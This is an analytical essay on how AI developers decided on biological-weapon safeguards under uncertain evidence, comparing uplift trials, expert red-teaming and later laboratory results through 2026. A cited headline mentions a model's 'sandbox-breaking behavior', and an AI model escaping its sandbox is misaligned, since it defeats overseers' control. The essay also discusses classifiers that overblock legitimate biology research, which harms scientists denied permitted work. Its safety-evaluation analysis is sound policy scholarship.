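A company that acts as a precaution may never have to say whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 but didn't say when it would reach a conclusion. The company in the example has no reason to find out, because it would keep the safeguards whatever it found.

Whether a threshold has been shown to be crossed matters when other promises depend on that finding. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The article criticized Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had changed how its safety levels worked in October 2024. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy defines capability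 thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered specific tests to give early warning of those thresholds.

The old wording would have allowed Anthropic to argue that it had never "reached" ASL-3 because it had made no finding about Opus 4, though it does not seem to have argued this. A promise that depends on a finding does little to constrain a company that can put off the finding indefinitely.

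A precautionary classification can be mistaken for proof of the danger. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although the same article reported that OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this.

The best reply is that people are just as well protected whether or not a model is shown to have crossed the threshold, since a finding that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 would not have improved its classifiers. This is a good answer for the two models, but it doesn't help anyone deciding what to do about other models. OpenAI warned in June that not all organisations would take the same precautions, and that AI with such biological abilities might soon be widely accessible. Governments and other developers would benefit from knowing whether these models help novices. A trial could therefore be worth running even if it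 would not affect one company's release decision, which is a good reason for companies to share the cost.

### The burden on biologists

Unnecessary safeguards also harm people. A scientist working on a vaccine may ask the same questions as someone planning an attack, and the model may refuse both. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody reports the experiments that refusals delay.

Anthropic's classifiers target long sequences of help with a weapon rather than single, commonly available facts. "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses," Kaplan told TIME, saying the company was aiming at the most harmful ones. Vetted organisations can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, and Anthropic can withdraw an exemption from any organisation that misuses it. Anthropic said it had greatly reduced the number of harmless requests that the classifiers block, but it published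 no rate in its account of the safeguards.

OpenAI's limits on dual-use assistance affect more ordinary laboratory work, including troubleshooting in virology and genetic engineering. OpenAI said it would err on the side of caution for the general public.

In the invented example, the company should drop the safeguards only if they did more than 180 units of harm, 18 times the assumed amount. The burden on biologists is therefore a better reason to keep safeguards narrow and grant exemptions quickly than to drop them. It could justify dropping them if the chance of danger were very small, or if blocked research would have saved many lives.

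### If the safeguards had not been ready

Precaution is much harder for a company that has not yet built its safeguards. If the company in the example had to delay its release to build them, their cost would rise from 10 units to 300.

| | Safeguards ready | Safeguards not built |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguards | 10 | 300 |
| Expected total cost with them | 30 | 320 |
| Expected total cost without them | 200 | 200 |
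| Chance of danger that justifies them | above 1.1% | above 33% |
| Average saving from the first trial | 0 | 48 |

With the same model and the same 20% chance of danger, the company would now prefer to release the model without the safeguards. The trial also becomes valuable, because an alarm would raise the estimated chance of danger to 50% and justify the delay. A company that does not prepare early needs better evidence to act than one that does, and it has more to lose from finding that evidence. The pressure to release without safeguards would probably be greater than the table shows, because the company would pay for the delay, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people.

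Both companies had written rules for what to do if a model's required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic said that if it could not apply ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it could use temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain topics. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model. OpenAI said it might delay a High model, limit who could use it, or turn off features. Neither company had to fall back on these rules for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because each launched its model with safeguards it considered sufficient.

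OpenAI may not have had all the required safeguards ready. Its framework requires a High model to have strong protection against both theft and misuse, but AI Lab Watch complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that the system card had only one uninformative paragraph on security. OpenAI did not explicitly say in the card that it had met its security standard for High models.

Both companies' rules were also voluntary. TIME pointed out that Anthropic itself judges whether it is following its policy and would face no outside penalty for breaking it except possible damage to its reputation. A company whose model was ready before its safeguards would have a strong incentive to decide that the model was far enough below the threshold.

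## How did other developers use trials and experts?

Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta used trials and experts in other ways. Google DeepMind took precautions for a new model mainly on the judgement of fifteen experts, with no trial. Meta ran a trial and released its model after finding no significant uplift. Amazon released one model after three specialists had scored its answers, and only later tested hundreds of novices.

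### Google DeepMind relied on experts

Google DeepMind's policy sets "critical capability levels", which work much like the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event, compared with what they could do without generative AI. The company also sets an alert threshold, which a model should reach before the level itself.

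Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) covers a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but that more detailed study was needed to decide whether the model had reached Level 1. Google DeepMind did not publish what result would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell whether Deep Think only just reached the threshold.

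Google DeepMind's Deep Think scored higher than the company's earlier models on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry. The company regards the knowledge these benchmarks test as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so high scores alone were limited evidence that the model was dangerous. Specialists also assessed its open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Many answers were more detailed than those of earlier models, and some were more accurate, but the model did not consistently help with all the steps where an attack is most likely to stall.

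The company named expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through selected scenarios. In a survey, they estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

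The survey asked experts to estimate the uplift that a trial would measure. A survey is much faster than a trial and can cover a whole attack, but the answers depend on what each expert thinks an attacker could do without the model, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that these estimates varied. For example, one expert might think the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, while another thinks it raises the chance from 5% to 10%. The first increase is larger as a ratio (5 versus 2), but the second is larger in percentage points (5 versus 0.4). Both experts might call this "substantial uplift" despite having very different views of the danger. Google DeepMind did not publish any of the estimates.

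Independent groups were also testing Deep Think, but had only interim results when the model card came out. They found that the model gave specific and sometimes actionable technical help, but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. In earlier models, such groups had found gaps that would keep an attacker with few resources from getting a complete and error-free protocol, and some of these gaps remained. Google DeepMind launched Deep Think with protections before the final results were in.

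Google DeepMind did not describe any controlled trial with people. It added in-depth red-teaming for Deep Think, and ran its full set of evaluations because the model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI counted five biological evaluations, four that a computer could grade and one that people graded. Google DeepMind chose the red-teaming scenarios partly based on early signals from its regular tests, much as OpenAI's framework uses deep dives to follow up on automated results.

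Because Google DeepMind could not rule out Level 1, it launched Deep Think with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. It wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to explain why it thought these measures were sufficient. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google DeepMind also said that its protection against theft of the model already met the standard for Level 1, a point OpenAI had left unclear for ChatGPT agent.

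### Amazon asked specialists first and novices later

Amazon's threshold is harder to reach. A model crosses it only if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that adds materially to public sources and lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 10% would increase the risk tenfold, but the novice would still not be able to reliably do this.

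In its launch report of 30 April, Amazon (2025) wrote that its evaluations, which included benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, had placed Nova Premier below this threshold. The report did not describe the design of any uplift study. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) also mentioned uplift studies, but the only biological test with people it described had no novices and no control group.

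Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that assesses national security risks from AI, gave Nova Premier 120 prompts on biology, and three specialists scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that specialists had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness.

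These scores don't measure uplift. Amazon's researchers later classed the test as expert scoring in a comparison of uplift studies. Nemesys called its analysis limited and exploratory, and concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability necessary but not sufficient to cross the biology threshold. Amazon declared the model safe for public release.

This test would not have been enough to clear Nova Premier under a rule like Anthropic's. But Nova Premier's score on a set of graduate-level science questions gave some reason to worry less about it than about Opus 4. Amazon reported 57% for Nova Premier and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. General science scores are only an indirect guide to biological risk, though. Amazon later reported that Nova Premier scored 30% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which is closer to that risk, and that this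 was above the expert virologists' average.

Amazon had also used specialists in earlier exercises. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that, for the first Nova models, eight experts in two teams wrote and refined radiological and nuclear plans over six hours. Deloitte, which also tested Claude for Anthropic, asked the models 30 biology questions and followed up on the worrying answers.

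Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for future models, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) soon reported a much larger uplift study, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys, which ran the study, found the model below both the overall threshold and the risk threshold for biology. But it found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, so Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for that subject.

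*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) described a trial of an unnamed pre-release model with 527 participants. Nemesys staff co-wrote the paper, and the main finding was again radiological uplift, so this may be the same study despite the different number of participants.

In the biology part, all participants had passed at least one college course in the life sciences, but none had completed a degree in the field. Forty-nine people wrote plans with the model, and 90 wrote them with only an internet search engine. Half of those 90 returned for a second day to revise their plans with the model. This design measures help with starting a plan separately from help with improving one, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not do in 2025. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the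 model, and staff removed remarks that would have revealed it.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, although specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. Across all four kinds of weapon, participants produced roughly 700 plans, counting revisions. Each plan received at least four reviews, so 67 specialists completed about 2,800 in total, which shows that grading on this scale is possible.

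Even a large trial can miss a moderate effect if its criteria for uplift are strict. In Amazon's study, an improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A model that was very good at starting plans but poor at improving them would not meet these criteria.

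By the approximation used earlier for trial sizes, a trial with groups of 49 and 90 could reliably detect a Cohen's d of about 0.44. If Amazon corrected for 20 comparisons, the smallest effect its trial could reliably detect would rise to about 0.65. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT agent could detect effects at least that small. It had fewer than 90 people per quiz, but it did not need to detect an effect on so many measures.

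Amazon also required the plans to reach a minimum chance of success. For biology, technical specialists put the average chance of a mass-casualty result at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at about 20%. Amazon compared the lower figure with its limit of 4%. That choice is defensible, because an attack fails if the science fails, and the technical specialists could best judge the science. But Amazon's overall rule counted a model as dangerous only if it exceeded every limit, whereas Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases leans towards treating a model as dangerous.

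### Meta found no significant uplift

Meta ran a trial before it released Llama 3 in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to plan an attack. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use Llama 3. Specialists graded the plans. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of releasing the model to be low.

Such results were normal at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, found that every study comparing a model against internet access had reported a non-significant increase in risk. Models were weaker then, but the trials were also poor at detecting moderate effects. Having participants work in pairs makes this problem worse, because each pair produces only one plan. For example, a trial with 40 people in each group would have only 20 plans per group, enough to reliably detect a Cohen's d of about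 0.8.

Meta would also have found it harder to correct a mistaken finding that its model was safe. It published Llama 3's weights, so anyone could download the model and train it not to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic could add filters or withdraw a model from their own services if new evidence worried them, but Meta could not recall downloaded copies. Its main precaution would have been to withhold the weights, which would have restricted honest users much more than a filter on a few topics. Meta therefore needed stronger evidence of safety than its competitors did, but it also had more to lose by demanding that evidence.

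Epoch AI considered Meta's biological evaluations of Llama 4, released in April 2025, less comprehensive than OpenAI's evaluations of o3 and o4-mini. It mentioned an uplift trial for Llama 3 but none for Llama 4, so Meta does not seem to run them routinely for its releases.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. This is wrong as a historical record, because OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024. The institute probably counted only tests of each company's current models, because it included Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models but not the earlier one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

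The institute gave no cut-off date. ChatGPT agent came out in the same month, so the institute may well have finished its comparison before OpenAI published the system card. Even if it had seen the card, it would have had to decide whether testing a product with safeguards counts as an uplift trial. Amazon was not among the seven companies.

The comparison still fairly represents how rare such trials were in mid-2025. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. It knew of no published information about biological evaluations at xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

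In the cases below, whether a developer added safeguards depended more on how it handled inconclusive evidence than on whether it had run a trial.

| Developer and model | Trial with people | Expert testing | Stated result for biology | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Written plans, 8–10 people per group, safeguards removed | Deloitte questioned the model over three days | Could not rule out the CBRN-3 threshold | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution |
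| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | Quizzes, 33–48 people per group, pre-release product | Three groups of specialists tested capability | No definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold | High safeguards as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | None described | Fifteen experts, plus independent testers | Alert threshold reached; Level 1 undecided | Extra protections as a precaution |
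| Amazon, Nova Premier (2025) | Uplift studies mentioned, but no design published | Three specialists scored responses to 120 prompts | Below the threshold | Released |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite (2026) | Nearly 800 participants | Nemesys ran the study and assessed the risk | Below the threshold | Released, with extra safeguards for radiological topics |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Teams of two, six hours of planning | Specialists graded the plans | No significant uplift | Released with open weights |

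## Did later evidence bear out the precaution?

The largest laboratory trial so far suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 did not greatly help novices. The trial did not confirm the danger that Anthropic and OpenAI had guarded against, but it was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Its results came out nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, when both companies had already extended their safeguards to newer models and were giving novices less and less weight in their reasoning.

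### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly similar to the people with basic STEM backgrounds described in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August. All ran without safety classifiers. The researchers did not say whether the models still had refusal training, but the tasks were harmless, so refusals were probably rare.

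The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The design avoided several weaknesses of the companies' own trials. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. Only four of the 76 people in that group admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

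Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome was how many people completed all three. The table combines the trial's results with the rounded figures in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
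|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The people with AI models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was one person, which is too small to be meaningful. They did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The people with AI models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

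Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. The estimated uplift ratio for a typical task of this kind was about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the AI models helped at all. The estimate was 1.3 for the core sequence.

The researchers also tracked partial progress. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. A group that was slightly more able to begin with could therefore lead at nearly every step.

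The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. When people had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had warned of errors like these. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture to them.

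### Was this the study Anthropic had co-sponsored?

It almost certainly was. Hong and colleagues named the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders, the same partners Anthropic had named in its September 2025 post. They also listed the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and thanked staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and four other AI developers for help with the design and operations. The laboratory work had ended two weeks before Anthropic's post.

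AI developers helped pay for a trial of their own products. Each of the two funders had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. Random assignment, blind assessment and public analysis code also make it hard for a funder to influence the result.

### How much the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with AI models would complete the core sequence. So few people completed it that the trial became much less informative. With five successes in the control group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with AI models had succeeded, which is about 2.6 times the control group's rate.

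The researchers estimated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the control group's success rate, tripling the odds multiplies the chance of success by about 2.65. By that estimate, the trial had about a one-in-four chance of missing an effect close to Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times.

Experts had also expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Hong and colleagues reported forecasts of 12% for the control group and 27% for the group with models, a ratio of 2.25. In a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the trial said the result led several people to lower their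 estimates of current risk somewhat.

These forecasts matter for the 2025 decisions because both companies had asked experts to judge how much a model would help other people. The forecasters overestimated both groups' performance, so besides misjudging AI, they underestimated how hard the laboratory work would be for beginners.

### What the trial implies about the 2025 decisions

The best argument that the precautions were unnecessary comes from Anthropic's limit of 2.8, which suits a laboratory trial better than a written one. The 95% ranges for completing the core sequence and for a typical task both happen to end at 2.62, just under the limit. If the estimate for a typical task follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is 1% or 2%. That chance was about a third in the written trial of Opus 4.

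However, the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and Active Site notes that the virus they made is generally considered simpler to produce than influenza. The written trial had measured help with planning, which adds to any help with laboratory work. If a model doubled a novice's chance of making a sound plan and multiplied the chance of carrying it out by 1.4, the novice's overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 2.8, which is Anthropic's limit.

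Participants also had at most 156 hours, while the attacker in the CBRN-3 threshold has up to a year. People with models got further on average, so extra time might have let more of them finish. But they might also have kept getting the same wrong advice about DNA.

The result is more relevant to Opus 4 than to ChatGPT agent. Participants could use Opus 4 from the first day, but they could also switch to other companies' models, so nobody can tell how much of the effect was due to Claude. ChatGPT agent came out during the trial, but the researchers do not list it among the models they provided. They do list o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and GPT-5, which was available only for about the last two weeks. The trial therefore gives some support to OpenAI's decision about o3, for which the company had published little reasoning.

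This result would not clearly have justified weaker safeguards even if Anthropic had known it in May 2025. In the earlier invented example, where the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, a reassuring trial could change the decision only if it missed fewer than about 3.6% of dangerous models. This trial would have missed a tripling of the odds 27% of the time. A company that started with a much lower estimate of the danger, or found the safeguards more burdensome, could reasonably have decided that the result did justify weaker safeguards.

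Waiting for the result would have been impractical anyway. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author thinks developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. He also thinks a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. That argument could have supported releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 until the results arrived, but Anthropic already had the stronger safeguards, so it had little reason to take the risk.

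### Newer models and better users

The trial provides much less evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, interfaces and people's skill in using them are changing. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, although Active Site intends to repeat the study.

Other work from around the same time suggests that the models contained more knowledge than the novices could use. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, published eight days after the laboratory study, novices with AI models outperformed even experts on some tasks. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a procedure for assembling DNA, and the model came up with a novel mechanism over several rounds of experiments. Most of the novices had failed at this kind of work, with or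 without AI. If the main obstacle is that beginners cannot ask the right questions or spot mistakes, a better interface could increase uplift even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

### Anthropic moves on to expert users

Anthropic does not seem to have published a final finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. In September 2025, it still described the safeguards as precautionary and said only the Opus 4 family had its biological classifiers. The biological risk results for Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, were mostly about ruling out ASL-4, but also included some automated ASL-3 tests.

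Anthropic had changed its language by November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote that it had applied ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". The model scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, passing the rule-in mark on both, while Opus 4 had passed it on only one. But Anthropic reported no new trial with novices, so the stronger evidence was about what the model could do alone.

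The new trial was for the next threshold, which concerns help to state programmes. Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and rubric, and Anthropic published results for three models. The control averages in the table are each score divided by its uplift ratio.

| Model | Average with the model | Control average (calculated) | Uplift ratio | Critical failures, out of 18 |
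|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, up from two in the Opus 4 trial, which raised the control group's score and so held down the ratio. The gain rose by almost half, from 22 percentage points with Opus 4 to 33 with Opus 4.5, while the ratio rose by less than a tenth.

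Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.5% below 2. Opus 4 had been about 10% below its limit for novices, and Anthropic had treated that as too close to rule out the danger. This time, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold and did not apply the stronger safeguards.

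Anthropic had some good reasons to treat the results differently. It considered the marks very conservative, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and these protocols averaged almost six. But it also admitted that its conclusion was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it did not know enough about state weapons programmes. That is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the same system card that current models were "significantly far away" from the threshold.

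The readiness of the safeguards may explain part of the difference, though Anthropic did not give this as a reason. The ASL-3 protections were almost finished when Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. Precaution would have been far more demanding the second time, because ASL-4 would have required defences against much stronger attackers.

Expert red-teaming produced a similar warning. One specialist spent two days with Opus 4.5 and found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that seemed credible. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign" and planned more testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model within a one-week window, but Anthropic did not publish the center's findings.

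These tests again used an earlier version of the model. This time Anthropic explained that trials and red-teaming take longer than automated tests. It relied on the automated scores to argue that the released version was no more capable than the one tested.

### The thresholds of 2026

In February 2026, the same month Hong and colleagues published their trial, Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new version as less focused on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models.

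Two thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, which is close to the subject of CBRN-3, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. According to the summary, Mythos Preview likely crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts time. This is a different measure from a novice's chance of success, so a model could save experts time even if the novices in a laboratory trial gained little.

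Uplift trials continued, and Anthropic listed a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among its biological tests for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But developers relied on trials less often for decisions about ordinary novices, and the difficult judgements concerned skilled users. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

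Anthropic then relied heavily on comparison with earlier models. It had already concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model. It treated the later Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and so gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. This method makes frequent releases quicker to assess, but any mistake in the judgement about the stronger model carries over to every decision based on it.

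The thresholds also kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy, so a model's status in 2026 cannot be compared directly with what Anthropic said about Opus 4.

### The safeguards in use

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. This doesn't show that anyone misused the models, but it does mean that Anthropic was applying the precaution less completely than the ASL-3 label implied.

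For ordinary users, the filters more often blocked too much. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November, it released Fable 5.2 and reported about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. The classifiers still stop most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

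These restrictions are far broader than the narrow filters Anthropic introduced with Opus 4. Part of the case for acting without proof in 2025 was that those filters would place only a small burden on biologists. Blocking most biology research requires stronger evidence, or at least quick access for legitimate scientists.

Some evidence of attempted misuse has emerged, though it doesn't involve novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Trained people may be the more immediate concern, as OpenAI's experts suggested in 2025. But evidence of attempted misuse does not show how much the model helped.

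### How OpenAI came to score High

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning version as High, again as a precaution and with the same disclaimer about "definitive evidence".

By October 2026, OpenAI was giving a different kind of reason for a High classification. It released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's High classification because it scored above the company's indicative thresholds for that level on three of four tests. The lack of such thresholds had been one of the main complaints about ChatGPT agent.

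One of these tests, on hazardous biological knowledge, has an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, based on its most frequent answer to each question over 32 attempts. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, because safety training may make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, and this raised the score to 85%.

This adjustment is cautious, but it probably did not change the result. The difference between the two scores implies that the model refused about 6.7% of the questions under this method. It answered about 84% of the rest correctly. If it had done equally well on the questions it refused, it would still have passed.

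The same test shows how much refusals can affect a score. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Astra scored only 63.3% before any adjustment. Without the adjustment, OpenAI could have mistaken Astra's refusals for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's 2025 test with novices had a similar problem, because it could not separate the effect of safeguards from a lack of capability.

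OpenAI's High classification now rests on something closer to a written rule, but the rule concerns the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests, on subjects such as troubleshooting and predicting how proteins behave, and describes none of them as a trial with people. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine whether a model can cause biological harm. Passing them therefore falls short of showing that a model meets OpenAI's 2025 definition of High, which was that it enables novices to create a threat.

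OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capability. The Critical level includes helping experts create new threats. As at Anthropic, the open question had shifted from whether models could help beginners to whether they could help people who already know the field.

### A default more than a finding

The precaution became the default at both companies. Each new leading model started with its predecessor's safeguards, and the company mainly asked whether the new model needed more. Stronger evidence of the models' capabilities gave the companies some reason to do this, but neither seems to have published a trial showing that its models greatly increase what novices can do in a laboratory.

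Anthropic has come closest to stating a finding. According to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Anthropic told prospective investors in October that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. This is more definite than anything Anthropic wrote about Opus 4. But companies use investor filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, and in this one Anthropic did not say whether the people helped would be novices.

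Anthropic has been more cautious on that narrower question. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, and it was uncertain even about that. That judgment is closer to the laboratory trial's result than to the fears of May 2025.

Anthropic had kept open the option of removing the safeguards from Opus 4. The best evidence for doing so came in February 2026. By then Opus 4 was no longer Anthropic's leading model, and the policy that defined the threshold was about to change.
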